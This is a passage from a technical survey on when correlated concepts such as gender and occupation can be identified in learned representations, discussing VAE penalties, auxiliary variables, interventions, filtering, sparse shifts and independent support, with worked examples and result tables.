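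Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2021) prove in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* that such a model can't reach the best possible likelihood if it is disentangled and the true factors are dependent. They assume that a smooth invertible map can turn the true distribution of the factors into the model's prior, which means that some entangled code does reach the optimum.

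The proof also gives the size of the penalty. If the rest of the decoder is correct, the loss in average log-likelihood is the divergence between the true distribution of the factors and the distribution that the model implies for them. Give $c_1$ and $c_2$ one coordinate each, and the model must treat them as independent. The best it can do is to get each factor's own distribution right, which leaves a loss equal to their mutual information:

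$$-\tfrac12\ln(1-\rho^2) = -\tfrac12\ln(1-0.64) \approx 0.51 \text{ nats}.$$

A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms. A loss of 0.51 nats means that the model gives a typical observation only 0.6 times the probability density it should. The remaining probability goes to combinations that rarely occur, such as tall people with tiny feet in Träuble and colleagues' example of body height and foot length.

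Now use the rescaled sum and difference instead:

$$u = \frac{c_1+c_2}{\sqrt{3.6}}, \qquad v = \frac{c_1-c_2}{\sqrt{0.4}}.$$

The variances of the sum and the difference are 3.6 and 0.4, so $u$ and $v$ both have variance 1. They are uncorrelated Gaussians and therefore independent. This code matches the prior exactly and loses nothing. The objective therefore favours the entangled code by 0.51 nats per observation.

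Some training methods, such as FactorVAE and β-TCVAE, increase this preference by adding a penalty for total correlation, a measure of dependence among the latent coordinates that equals mutual information when there are only two. A nearly noiseless code with one coordinate per factor would again incur about 0.51 nats, multiplied by the weight of the penalty.

"Entangled" here means that a coordinate mixes two factors, which doesn't rule out separate concept directions. In the sum-and-difference code, raising $c_1$ by 1 moves the point by (0.53, 1.58), wherever it starts, and raising $c_2$ by 1 moves it by (0.53, −1.58). Each factor therefore has its own direction, and the cosine between the two is −0.8. Because of the correlation, these directions are neither aligned with the axes nor perpendicular to each other, but a linear probe could still read each factor perfectly.

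A nonlinear code can be worse. In the table of four Spanish words, 90% of the words for each gender fit the stereotype, and so do 90% of the words for each occupation. Whether a word fits the stereotype is therefore independent of its occupation, although its gender is not. Under an independent prior, a code with one bit for occupation and one for gender would lose 0.37 nats, while a code with one bit for occupation and one for fitting the stereotype would lose nothing. With occupation and stereotype fit as the coordinates, the four words form the crossed square from the previous section, up to a reflection, and no line separates the words for women from the words for men. The theorems above don't cover this case, because binary concepts have no density, but the preference for independent coordinates is the same.

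The penalty comes from the fixed prior. A model that could learn a correlation of 0.8 in its prior would not penalize the code with one coordinate per factor, but it would also not penalize the code that replaces $c_2$ with $1.6c_1-c_2$, so the two codes would again score equally.

### The experiments on correlated images

Träuble and colleagues tested whether VAEs really behave this way. They used three collections of artificial or controlled images: Shapes3D (coloured objects in a room), dSprites (flat shapes) and MPI3D (a robot arm). In each experiment they made one pair of factors correlated and sampled the other factors uniformly. With the factors scaled to run from 0 to 1, the probability of a combination was proportional to

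$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{(c_1-c_2)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where a smaller $\sigma$ gives a stronger correlation. For factors with a continuous range, the three values they used, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7, correspond to correlations of roughly 0.77, 0.40 and 0.16. At the strongest setting, the most mismatched combination is only about four millionths as likely as a matching one.

In each of the 16 settings, they trained 180 models without labels, one for each combination of six types of VAE, six regularization strengths and five random seeds. This gave 2,880 models in total. To measure mixing, they trained decision trees to predict each factor from the latent coordinates. A pair of factors scores higher when the same coordinates are important for predicting both.

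| Correlated pair | Images | $\sigma=0.2$ | $\sigma=0.4$ | $\sigma=0.7$ | No correlation | Other pairs at $\sigma=0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object size and viewing angle | Shapes3D | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Orientation and horizontal position | dSprites | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Two movements of the arm | MPI3D | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Object colour and size | Shapes3D | 0.29 | 0.28 | – | – | 0.07 |
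| Object colour and viewing angle | Shapes3D | 0.25 | 0.23 | – | – | 0.10 |

Mixing increased with correlation in all three datasets, but the effect was much larger in Shapes3D than in the other two. Most standard disentanglement scores did not detect it, partly because they average over all the factors.

The concepts mixed in a way that matched the theory. In models trained on Shapes3D data where size and angle were strongly correlated, one coordinate typically followed their sum, which is the main line of the correlation, where both change together. Another followed their difference, which is the smaller variation at right angles to that line.

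Träuble and colleagues also examined the Shapes3D model with the best disentanglement score at the strongest correlation. It correctly reconstructed large objects at small angles, a combination effectively absent from its training data. In its latent space, the lines of equal size and equal angle formed a slanted grid, and the new combinations extended this grid. Four other models showed similar patterns. In such a grid, each factor has roughly one direction, so this is evidence that correlated factors can keep separate directions even when every axis of the code mixes them. The evidence comes from a few selected models, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

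A few labels were enough to undo most of the mixing. Träuble and colleagues fitted a linear regression from the two mixed coordinates to the true size and angle. With 100 labelled images, less than 0.02% of those available, the average score fell from 0.38 to 0.17 at the strongest correlation and from 0.26 to 0.10 at the second strongest. With 10,000 labels, the first score fell only to 0.15. Linear regression failed in some settings, notably for colour, which has no natural order. A small neural network with 1,000 labels lowered the score for colour and size from 0.30 to 0.16, but the score for colour and angle only from 0.25 to 0.20.

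Weak supervision during training worked even better. The learner received counterfactual pairs, images that differed in a single factor, without being told which factor differed. The pairs came from the correlated distribution, so they never broke the correlation, and the change in a correlated factor was usually small. Even so, the 360 models trained this way were much better disentangled, and many had perfect scores at every strength of correlation. Another 1,020 models, trained on pairs that simulated interventions on a factor, gave similar results.

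### Do real architectures escape the theorem?

The impossibility theorem lets the decoder be any function, whereas a real network has a particular architecture and way of learning. Locatello and colleagues acknowledge this gap, and *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that some models may naturally converge to the solution with the true factors. This is possible because the theorem only rules out a guarantee for all data, so a network whose biases happen to suit its data could still succeed.

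The VAEs of the time didn't reliably separate the factors. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 of them on seven image datasets, using six methods, six regularization strengths and 50 random seeds. On average, the method explained only 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores, and the method and strength together explained 59%, with the rest due to the random seed. Some runs separated the factors well, but no measure computed without labels could reliably identify those runs.

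The factors in that study were independent, so the objective scored the right code and a mixed one equally. When factors are correlated, a mixed code scores better, and the network's biases have to overcome that difference. They seem able to do so when it is small. For Gaussian factors with a correlation of 0.16, the right code scores only about 0.01 nats worse, and Träuble and colleagues conclude that their models still separated factors this weakly correlated.

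Later theorists imposed explicit restrictions instead of hoping for a useful bias. Gresele and colleagues require the factors to move the observation in directions at right angles to one another. They prove that this excludes Darmois's solutions whenever the observed variables are dependent. *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* proves that the factors are identifiable under the stricter condition that the decoder preserves angles.

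These results assume independent factors, and the restriction can be unhelpful without that assumption. Suppose the observation is the pair $(c_1, c_2)$, with a correlation of 0.8. In the sum-and-difference code, raising $u$ moves the observation along (1, 1) and raising $v$ moves it along (1, −1). These directions are at right angles, so the mixed code satisfies the restriction. It is the only linear code, up to order and sign, that both satisfies the restriction and fits an independent Gaussian prior. VAEs may have a similar bias. Träuble and colleagues cite a theoretical result that VAEs favour the principal axes of the data, which for two equally variable, correlated factors are the sum and the difference.

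Changing the prior is more promising for correlated concepts. *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information* (2022) assumes that the factors come from a mixture of Gaussian clusters, which allows them to be dependent overall. If the decoder is also invertible and piecewise linear, as many neural networks are, the data determine the factors up to a linear map and a shift, so each factor has its own direction. Recovering the individual factors up to order, scale and shift requires further conditions, including that the factors' spreads change by different ratios between two clusters. Other work drops independence and requires only that the factors have independent support, meaning that every combination of their values can occur.

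A softmax language model differs from all these models in a more basic way, because it has no prior over latent factors and each context in its training data comes with a next token that acts as a label. Without the prior, it doesn't incur the 0.51-nat penalty.

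## Changes in the data that identify dependent concepts

The impossibility theorem of Locatello and colleagues assumes that the learner sees samples from one unchanging distribution. If the distribution changes in ways the learner can observe, the data can identify concepts even when they are correlated. The changes can come from known contexts, experiments on one concept at a time, filtering, or pairs of similar inputs.

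### Contexts in which the concepts are independent

Pooling contexts can make gender and occupation correlated even if they are independent within each context, as the earlier hospital ward example showed. Suppose a corpus mentions only nurses and engineers, half of them on hospital pages and half on building-site pages. On a hospital page, a person is female with probability 0.95 and, independently, a nurse with probability 0.95. On a building-site page, both probabilities are 0.05. The pooled correlation is 0.81, but a learner given the page type can treat the two concepts as independent.

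*Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner, 2018) uses the term "auxiliary variable" for any extra information observed alongside the data, such as a time index or the history of a series. Its method trains a classifier to distinguish real pairs of an observation and its auxiliary variable from pairs in which the auxiliary variable is random.

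Khemakhem and colleagues built the idea into a VAE. Its prior over $n$ concepts depends on the auxiliary variable $u$, and the concepts are independent once $u$ is known:

$$p(z \mid u) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{Q_i(z_i)}{Z_i(u)} \exp\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{k} T_{ij}(z_i)\,\lambda_{ij}(u)\Big).$$

Here $T_{i1},\dots,T_{ik}$ are statistics of concept $i$, such as its value and its square, and $\lambda_{ij}(u)$ is the weight that context $u$ gives to each. The decoder can be any function that never maps two different sets of concept values to the same observation. The variability condition is that there are $nk+1$ contexts $u_0,\dots,u_{nk}$ for which the matrix

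$$L = \big(\lambda(u_1)-\lambda(u_0),\ \dots,\ \lambda(u_{nk})-\lambda(u_0)\big)$$

is invertible. Under these and some milder conditions, the learned statistics equal the true ones up to an invertible linear map and a shift.

The proof resembles the derivation of the log-ratio formula for the softmax model. Subtracting an observation's log-density in context $u_0$ from its log-density in context $u_l$ cancels the terms for the decoder and for $Q_i$, which are the same in both contexts. The difference is linear in the statistics, with coefficients $\lambda(u_l)-\lambda(u_0)$. Two models that fit the data must agree on this difference for every context, and if $L$ is invertible, the resulting equations have a unique solution for the true statistics in terms of the learned ones.

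Two concepts with one statistic each need three contexts, so hospitals and building sites are not enough. For binary concepts, the weights are log-odds. Both are 2.94 on hospital pages and −2.94 on building-site pages, so the only difference between contexts is (5.89, 5.89). A neutral page with log-odds of (0, 0) would add a third context, but its difference from the others lies along the same line. Pages about a women's engineering college, with log-odds of (2.94, −2.94), would instead make $L$ invertible. The contexts must therefore shift the concepts in different proportions, and no number of contexts on the line from "female nurse" to "male engineer" would be enough.

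The theorem concerns continuous concepts and observations, so the binary example illustrates the condition but isn't covered by the theorem. Khemakhem and colleagues extended the theorem to discrete observations but withdrew the extension after finding an error in the proof. Their simulations still suggest that a similar result holds.

When the concepts are continuous, two contexts can fail to identify the right code. For example, both concepts might have a variance of 1 within each context, with means of (2, 2) on hospital pages and (−2, −2) on building-site pages. Their pooled correlation is then 0.8. The rescaled sum and difference of the concepts, like the concepts themselves, are independent within each context, and only the mean of the sum changes between contexts. The sum-and-difference code therefore fits the data as well as the right code does.

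A third context with means of (2, −2) guarantees that the learned coordinates are a linear map of the concepts. Khemakhem and colleagues prove that when the concepts are Gaussian and only their means change, the data aren't enough to restrict this map to reordering and rescaling the concepts. If the variances change too, each concept has two changing statistics, and five suitable contexts identify two concepts up to their order and a separate transformation of each.

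In one of their simulations, with five concepts and 40 contexts of 1,000 observations each, the average correlation between the learned coordinates and the true concepts was above 0.95. An ordinary VAE, a β-VAE and a β-TCVAE all failed to recover the concepts. But the theorem concerns infinite data, and *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) points out that the theorem doesn't establish how many observations are enough.

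### Interventions when one concept causes the other

The concepts are not independent within a context if one directly influences the other. For example, women may be more likely than men to become nurses even in the same town and at the same hospital. Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions*, therefore replace statistical independence with the requirement that an intervention can change each variable's mechanism separately. They distinguish soft interventions, which change how a variable depends on its causes; perfect interventions, which remove that dependence but let the variable keep varying at random; and do-interventions, which fix the variable at one value.

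To see why interventions are needed, let gender $g$ influence occupation $o$ according to

$$o = 0.8g + 0.6e,$$

where $g$ and $e$ are independent and have variance 1. Both concepts are continuous here for simplicity. If gender moves the representation along (1, 0) and occupation moves it along (0, 1), then the representation is

$$g\,(1,0) + o\,(0,1) = g\,(1, 0.8) + e\,(0, 0.6).$$

The right-hand side is a model with two independent concepts that fits the data perfectly. Its gender direction is (1, 0.8), 39 degrees from the true one, because it includes the effect of gender on occupation. Subtracting the average man from the average woman gave the same wrong direction in the earlier example.

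A perfect intervention on occupation distinguishes the two models. It makes occupation independent of gender, so the two coordinates become uncorrelated, whereas the wrong model predicts that they stay correlated. Changing only the variance of gender doesn't distinguish them, because both models predict the same result. Squires and colleagues give a numerical example of this.

Squires and colleagues prove that when the causal relations and the map to the observations are both linear, one perfect intervention per concept, together with data collected without intervention, identifies the concepts and their causal graph, except for the concepts' labels and scales. In the worst case, fewer interventions are not enough. Soft interventions reveal which concepts are upstream of which, but not the exact causal graph.

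In their proof, Squires and colleagues compare the inverse covariance matrices of the observations with and without each intervention. The difference has rank one if the targeted concept has no causes among the other concepts, and rank two otherwise. A learner can therefore find the concepts without such causes first and then proceed to the concepts they affect. In simulations with five concepts and ten observed variables, the errors shrank as the sample grew from 2,500 to 250,000. In another simulation, with parameters estimated from data on lung cancer cells, the effects were weaker, and Squires and colleagues used between one million and 100 million samples.

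The learner doesn't have to know the name of each intervention's target. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) proves that knowing which interventions share a target is equivalent to knowing the targets up to relabelling. But recovering all the concepts up to order and scale requires an intervention on each one, as *Causal Component Analysis* (2023) notes. *Linear causal disentanglement via higher-order cumulants* (2024) extends the sufficiency result to models with more concepts than observed dimensions, where covariances are no longer enough and the concepts must be non-Gaussian.

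Other theorems allow nonlinear maps from the concepts to the observations. *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) keeps the linear causal model. It shows that the data determine the causal order and the intervention targets up to relabelling, provided that no intervention changes only a concept's noise.

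Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Interventional Causal Representation Learning*, make no assumption about the causal model, but require the map from concepts to observations to be a polynomial that never sends two points to the same place. They first prove that any autoencoder with a polynomial decoder of the same degree recovers the concepts up to an invertible linear map and a shift, provided that the concepts together vary in every direction. A do-intervention on concept $i$ then isolates it. The learner requires one of its coordinates to be constant in the data from the intervention. By the first result, that coordinate has the form

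$$\hat z_k = \alpha\cdot z_{-i} + \beta z_i + \gamma,$$

where $z_{-i}$ stands for all the other concepts. The intervention fixes $z_i$ while the other concepts vary in every direction, so $\hat z_k$ can be constant only if $\alpha = 0$. The coordinate then depends on $z_i$ alone. For maps that are not polynomials, the result is only approximate and requires several interventions on each concept, with different fixed values.

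This argument doesn't depend on how the concept was fixed. Ahuja and colleagues observe that a subset of ordinary data also works, such as all images with a certain background colour. The nurses in *Bias in Bios* are such a subset. If a coordinate is a linear function of gender and occupation and takes the same value for all the nurses, it can't depend on gender. The imbalance between women and men doesn't matter as long as both are present.

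### Filtering on a concept

*Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) distinguishes observing a variable's value, which preserves the causal relationships behind it, from intervening, which forces the value. Selecting the nurses in the table of four Spanish words gives a group that is 90% women. If gender influences occupation and someone instead assigned nursing jobs at random, about half of the nurses would be women.

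Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *From Causal to Concept-Based Representation Learning*, show that selection can nevertheless identify concepts. They assume that the observations come from latent variables $Z$ through an invertible, differentiable but otherwise arbitrary function. A concept is a linear map $A$ applied to $Z$. It has value $b$ on the affine subspace $AZ = b$, a flat surface that need not pass through the origin. The simplest concepts, called atomic, each have a single vector $a$ and value $a\cdot Z$. The theorem assumes that concepts are linear in some latent space and concerns whether the data determine them, so it doesn't explain why a network would represent them linearly.

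Each dataset comes from filtering a base dataset with distribution $p$. The person collecting the data judges the concept with some Gaussian error of variance $\sigma^2$, so filtering on an atomic concept gives

$$p_C(z) \propto p(z)\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{(a\cdot z-b)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

Dividing by $p(z)$ leaves a function of the selected concept alone, so any correlation in the base data cancels. A binary filter for women has the same property. Suppose it passes 90% of the women and 10% of the men in the four-word corpus:

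| | Share of corpus | Chance of passing | Share after filtering | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 1.8 |
| Female engineer | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 1.8 |
| Male nurse | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| Male engineer | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.2 |

Filtering raises the share of nurses from 50% to 82%, but the ratio in the last column depends only on gender. A classifier that optimally distinguishes the filtered data from the base data would therefore use gender and ignore occupation. This holds only if the filter doesn't use occupation to guess gender. If it missed female engineers more often than female nurses, the ratio would depend on both concepts.

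To identify $n$ atomic concepts, the theorem requires their vectors to be linearly independent. For any two concepts, some filter must also select on the first but not on the second. Another condition on the filters and their values requires at least $n+1$ filtered datasets in addition to the base dataset. Identifying gender and occupation would thus require at least four datasets in total, such as the whole corpus, women, nurses, and male engineers. Replacing male engineers with female nurses would violate the condition on filter values, because every filter on gender would then select women and every filter on occupation would select nurses.

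The concepts are then identifiable up to order, scale, shift and a linear change of the latent space, so the data don't determine the angles between concepts, as Rajendran and colleagues note. The main advantage over interventions is that the number of datasets needed depends on how many concepts the learner wants, not on how many exist. Learning five concepts in a system with 1,000 latent variables takes seven datasets, while recovering the whole system takes about 1,000 interventions.

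Rajendran and colleagues tested the theory on synthetic data with two to four concepts, training a network to distinguish each filtered dataset from the base. A linear map from the learned values to the true ones explained 94–99% of the variance.

Rajendran and colleagues also examined two versions of CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. A caption such as "a red flower" resembles a filter on the concepts it mentions. They estimated a direction for each attribute of the Shapes3D images and measured unseen images along it. In one version, the average readings were 8.2 for cubes, 2.9 for cylinders, −3.6 for balls and −11.8 for ellipsoids, with standard deviations between 1.4 and 3.1. The theory predicts that two models' readings of a concept are linearly related. The correlation between the two versions' readings was 0.95 for shape and 0.83 to 0.86 for the three colours,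 but only 0.53 for size. Shapes3D contains every combination of its attributes equally often, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model separates correlated concepts. They also say that their results don't explain CLIP's behaviour, because its training objective differs from the one in their theory.

*Learning Interpretable Concepts* (2024), another version of the paper, applies the framework to truthfulness in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. An existing method computes a fixed vector from the average difference between true and false answers and adds it to the model's activations. Rajendran and colleagues instead gave more weight to the training examples most similar to the current input. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, was 25.7% with no change to the activations, 28.8% with the fixed vector and 29.5% with their method. Their method also raised the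 model's loss on ordinary text more, from 2.16 to 2.61, compared with 2.41 for the fixed vector. This experiment involved only one concept, so it is less relevant to separation than an earlier finding that stronger steering made answers more truthful but less helpful. Rajendran and colleagues take that finding as a sign that truthfulness and helpfulness share an atomic concept.

### Classes that involve different concepts

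Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, don't assume that concepts are linear. The learner knows the class of each observation, such as "shark" or "turtle", and each class affects some concepts but not others. As in Khemakhem and colleagues' work, the concepts must be independent given the class. For example, wings and feathers are correlated across all animals, but Zheng and colleagues suggest that they are independent among birds.

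For any two classes, the theory separates the concepts that only one class involves from all the concepts of the other class. To separate every concept, Zheng and colleagues require structural diversity, which means that each concept has a group of classes in which exactly one class involves it and the other classes together involve every other concept.

Hospital and building-site pages fail this condition because each kind of page affects both gender and occupation. Nursing manuals and advertisements for maternity clothes could satisfy it if the manuals affected only occupation and the advertisements affected only gender. Under structural diversity and some technical conditions, a learner that uses the fewest possible links between classes and concepts recovers each concept, up to the order of the concepts and a separate invertible transformation of each. Similar theorems often require at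 least $2n+1$ classes, but this one does not.

In simulations, the learned concepts matched the true ones better when the data had the required structure. The evidence from real images is weaker because it relies on looking at what each learned coordinate changes. Separate coordinates appeared to control heel height and ankle width in pictures of ankle boots, but some concepts remained entangled in photographs of faces.

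### Sparse shifts between paired inputs

Träuble and colleagues' VAEs separated correlated factors much better when trained on pairs of images that differed in one factor. Joshi and colleagues (2025) allow the inputs in a pair to differ in several unknown concepts, as long as the shift between them is sparse, meaning most concepts stay the same.

Suppose that the embedding is a linear function of the concepts, $f(x) = Az + c$. For a pair of inputs,

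$$f(x') - f(x) = A(z'-z).$$

Many codes can reconstruct these differences perfectly, but a code that mixes the concepts usually needs more non-zero coordinates. Suppose 40% of pairs differ only in gender, 40% only in occupation and 20% in both. A code with one coordinate per concept averages $0.4 + 0.4 + 2\times0.2 = 1.2$ non-zero coordinates per pair. The sum-and-difference code uses two coordinates when a single concept changes and one when both change by the same amount, for an average of 1.8. Choosing the sparsest code therefore recovers the concepts up to order and scale.

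The result depends on which changes are common. Suppose instead that 80% of pairs replace a male engineer with a female nurse or the reverse, 10% change only gender and 10% change only occupation. The right code now averages 1.8 non-zero coordinates. A code with one direction for gender and another for the joint change averages 1.1, so the wrong code is sparser. If the two changes varied independently in size, the joint changes would point in many directions and the right code would again be the sparsest. Changes in binary concepts can't vary in size, so the right code is the sparsest only if each single change is more common than the joint change.

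### Are there such changes in a text corpus?

Rajendran and colleagues say that the training data of large language models are diverse enough to essentially satisfy their assumptions, but they don't test this. Whether the data satisfy them probably depends on the kind of change.

Genres and topics are the most plausible auxiliary variables. A language model can usually infer them from the preceding text, and a large corpus contains far more than $nk+1$ of them. It is less clear that genres and topics shift concepts in different proportions. For gender and occupation, this requires text in which women are common and nurses are rare, such as the newsletter of a society for women engineers. It is more doubtful that concepts are independent within a genre. For example, doctors and nurses appear on the same hospital pages with different gender ratios. Dividing contexts more finely would remove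 some of this dependence, but not the part that comes from one concept influencing the other.

Lists of nurses, women's magazines and captioned photographs are also datasets filtered by a concept. But writers and editors rarely select on only one concept. The editors of a women's magazine also choose topics they expect women to read about, so the ratio of a text's probability in the magazine to its probability in the rest of the corpus doesn't depend only on gender.

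Real interventions are rarer. One example would be a textbook that assigns each character's gender by coin toss, which makes gender independent of occupation even when the two are usually associated. Job advertisements that print both the masculine and feminine forms, as in *enfermero/a*, have a similar effect on the wording, but not on the gender of the people who take the jobs.

Sparse shifts in a corpus include translations, revised editions and successive versions of encyclopaedia articles. Translations change the language and keep most of the meaning, so they should separate language from other concepts well. Edits that change only a person's gender are probably much less common. However, ordinary next-token prediction doesn't compare the embeddings of two versions of a sentence, so these pairs can influence the model only through the predictions that each version requires. The theory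 of sparse shifts therefore applies more directly to analysing a trained model than to training one.

Some dependencies survive in any corpus. Every widow has been married, so no filter or edit can produce one who has not. Other dependencies are facts about the world, and fiction can break them. There has been no female pope in modern times, but there are novels about one. The date a text was written is harder to separate from its topic, because no text written in 1850 describes a smartphone, even though a novel written today can put one in 1850. Rajendran and colleagues give the extreme case of an observer for whom every red object is large and every large object is red. This observer cannot tell whether the word "red" refers to the color or the size.

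## Which combinations of concepts must appear in the data

A learner can't separate two perfectly correlated concepts without further assumptions. In the Spanish example, the correlation is perfect when *enfermera* and *ingeniero* are the only words in the corpus. In the notation $r(s,t) = m + s\,a + t\,b + st\,c$, where $a$ is the gender part and $b$ the occupation part, these two words have the vectors

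$$m + c + (a+b) \quad\text{and}\quad m + c - (a+b).$$

The vectors determine the sum $a+b$, but not how much of it belongs to gender and how much to occupation. Labels don't help, because every label for gender is also a label for occupation. Wang and Jordan (2021), in *Desiderata for Representation Learning*, describe a method for finding features that cause a label rather than merely accompany it. They point out that when a real cause and a spurious feature are perfectly correlated, the method finds neither.

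One more word is enough if the representation is additive ($c = 0$). With *ingeniera* in the corpus, the step from *ingeniero* to *ingeniera* gives the gender direction, and the step from *ingeniera* to *enfermera* gives the occupation direction. Together they determine the position of the missing *enfermero*. The gender direction can also come from another occupation. If the corpus contains both *maestro* and *maestra* (male and female teacher), the step between them also applies to nurses and engineers. But a learner can't check additivity on combinations it has never seen.

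### Independent support

When the correlation is strong but not perfect, rare combinations can still separate the concepts. Wang and Jordan propose replacing statistical independence with independent support, which requires only that every combination of the concepts' values can occur:

$$\mathrm{supp}(z_1,\dots,z_d) = \mathrm{supp}(z_1)\times\dots\times\mathrm{supp}(z_d).$$

The earlier corpus with shares of 0.499, 0.001, 0.001 and 0.499 satisfies this despite its correlation of 0.996.

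Wang and Jordan prove that concepts have independent support if they don't influence one another and if their common causes never rule out any value. For example, a hospital page can make women and nurses more likely, as long as men and engineers remain possible. The condition fails for rabbits and the sea in a collection of animal pictures, because rabbits don't live in the sea.

This condition can rule out a code that mixes factors. Suppose two factors each range from 0 to 1 and every combination is possible, so the data fill a square. If the code consists of their sum and difference, the difference must be 0 when the sum is 0, but can be anything from −1 to 1 when the sum is 1. The codes then fill a diamond instead of a rectangle, however strongly the factors are correlated. Training a VAE with an independent prior favors such a code when the factors are correlated, whereas requiring independent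 support rules it out.

Wang and Jordan also prove an identifiability theorem about two representations of the same data that both fill a box. The representations differ only in the order of their coordinates and a separate stretching of each, provided that the map between them is one-to-one and differentiable, and that whether one coordinate depends on another is the same everywhere. The last condition is necessary because a map could otherwise swirl the middle of a square and leave its edges alone. The result would still fill the square, but its coordinates would mix the factors in the middle. Other researchers found a counterexample to an earlier version of the theorem.

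The theorem doesn't cover two cases from the earlier sections, Gaussian factors and binary concepts. Gaussian factors have no bounds, so they fill the whole plane, as do their sum and difference. Binary concepts don't fill a box, and the presence of every combination isn't enough to tell which variables are the concepts. In the four-word corpus, gender and occupation have independent support, but so do occupation and whether a word fits the stereotype. The crossed square, in which no line separates women from men, therefore also passes the test for independent support.

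### Computing the criterion

To score a representation, Wang and Jordan rescale each coordinate to run from 0 to 1. They then draw random points in the resulting box and measure the distance from each to the nearest data point. The score is the largest of these distances. With enough data, a filled box scores 0. The diamond above scores about 0.35, the distance from a corner of the box to the nearest edge of the diamond.

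The score was tested on four image datasets, each subsampled until the true factors had correlations above 0.8. Each trial compared the true factors with a random polynomial mixture of them. The score correctly identified the true factors in 89% to 99.8% of trials, depending on the dataset. Total correlation, which measures statistical dependence, did so in 86% of trials on one dataset but only 7% to 16% on the other three, where it usually gave the mixture the better score.

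Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support*, arrived at the same idea independently. They consider only pairs of coordinates, since no realistic dataset contains every combination of many factors. For a batch of codes $Z$, their penalty is

$$\sum_{i<j}\ \max_{p\in Z_i,\ q\in Z_j}\ \min_{z\in Z}\ \big\|(p,q)-(z_i,z_j)\big\|,$$

where $Z_i$ is the set of values that coordinate $i$ takes in the batch. If a batch contains only the codes (0, 0) and (1, 1), the missing combinations (0, 1) and (1, 0) are each at distance 1 from the nearest code, so the penalty is 1. A single example of each missing combination reduces the penalty to 0, however common the other two are. Moving every code to the same point would also reduce it to 0, so Roth and colleagues combine the penalty with a loss for reconstructing the image.

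They trained more than 20,000 models and scored them on test images with uncorrelated factors. A score of 100 means each coordinate helps predict only one factor. The table gives median scores for a standard β-VAE with and without the penalty. In the last column, one factor is correlated with all the others.

| Images | Penalty | No correlation | One pair | Two pairs | Three pairs | One with all |
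|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | No | 70.7 | 71.6 | 55.6 | 37.1 | 38.0 |
| Shapes3D | Yes | 91.2 | 80.9 | 67.6 | 47.9 | 63.5 |
| dSprites | No | 32.2 | 9.5 | 7.5 | – | 11.4 |
| dSprites | Yes | 49.9 | 19.7 | 17.3 | – | 15.8 |
| MPI3D | No | 25.6 | 20.5 | 23.6 | 11.6 | 11.8 |
| MPI3D | Yes | 32.8 | 28.4 | 28.0 | 14.3 | 16.1 |

The penalty helped in every setting. On MPI3D, the best models used only the penalty and the reconstruction loss, without the β-VAE's independent prior. But most scores still fell as more factors became correlated, and they stayed very low on dSprites. The scores also measure whether each factor has its own axis, so a slanted grid in which each factor has its own direction would score poorly.

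In these experiments, the support was only formally independent. For correlated pairs, Roth and colleagues used Träuble and colleagues' formula with $\sigma = 0.1$, which makes the most mismatched combination about $2\times10^{-22}$ times as likely as a matching one, so it would never occur in practice.

Frequency also matters when the penalty is computed on small batches. If *ingeniera* makes up 0.1% of the words, 94% of batches of 64 words don't contain it. The penalty would then usually treat a possible combination as missing and push the model to change a code that was already correct.

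Roth and colleagues also used the penalty as a label-free measure of quality, which Locatello and colleagues had lacked. On Shapes3D, a lower penalty on the training data was associated with better separation on the test data, though the association was weaker when the training factors were strongly correlated.

### Classifiers for unseen combinations

Labels make it possible to ask when a classifier that learns gender from some combinations of gender and occupation will be right about the others. When a linear classifier can separate two classes perfectly, gradient descent on the logistic loss keeps lengthening the weight vector, because this always reduces the loss. The vector's direction converges to that of the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest points of both classes.

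This limit depends on which points are in the data, but not on how often each occurs. It would therefore be the same whether *ingeniera* had a share of 0.05 or 0.001.

The limit depends on the angle between the concept directions. In the slanted parallelogram, *ingeniero* is at (0, 0), *ingeniera* at (1, 0), *enfermero* at (2, 1) and *enfermera* at (3, 1). A gender classifier trained on every word except *enfermero* puts its boundary on the vertical line halfway between *ingeniero* and *ingeniera*, the nearest points of the two classes. *Enfermero* lies to the right of that line, so the classifier labels it female. In the square, a classifier trained on any three of the words labels the fourth correctly.

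Transforming the slanted parallelogram into the square by a change of coordinates doesn't alter a softmax model's probabilities, but it affects what a new classifier learns, because the margin that matters for gradient descent depends on the coordinates.

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, turn this observation into a theorem, using the maximum-margin result of Soudry and colleagues. They consider a fixed encoder and a separate linear classifier for each concept, and they specify which training sets count as valid. They then set three requirements:

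- **Divisibility:** for every combination of concepts, some point in the representation space receives that combination from the classifiers.
- **Transferability:** classifiers trained on any valid set are right about every combination.
- **Stability:** classifiers trained on different valid sets give the same probabilities for every input.

Transferability implies divisibility, which Uselis and colleagues list separately because it limits how few dimensions a representation can have.

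For $k$ binary concepts, they prove that the three requirements force the vector of every combination $c$ to have the form

$$z_c = \sum_{i=1}^{k} u_{i,c_i}, \qquad (u_{i,1}-u_{i,0})\cdot(u_{j,1}-u_{j,0}) = 0 \ \text{ for } i\neq j.$$

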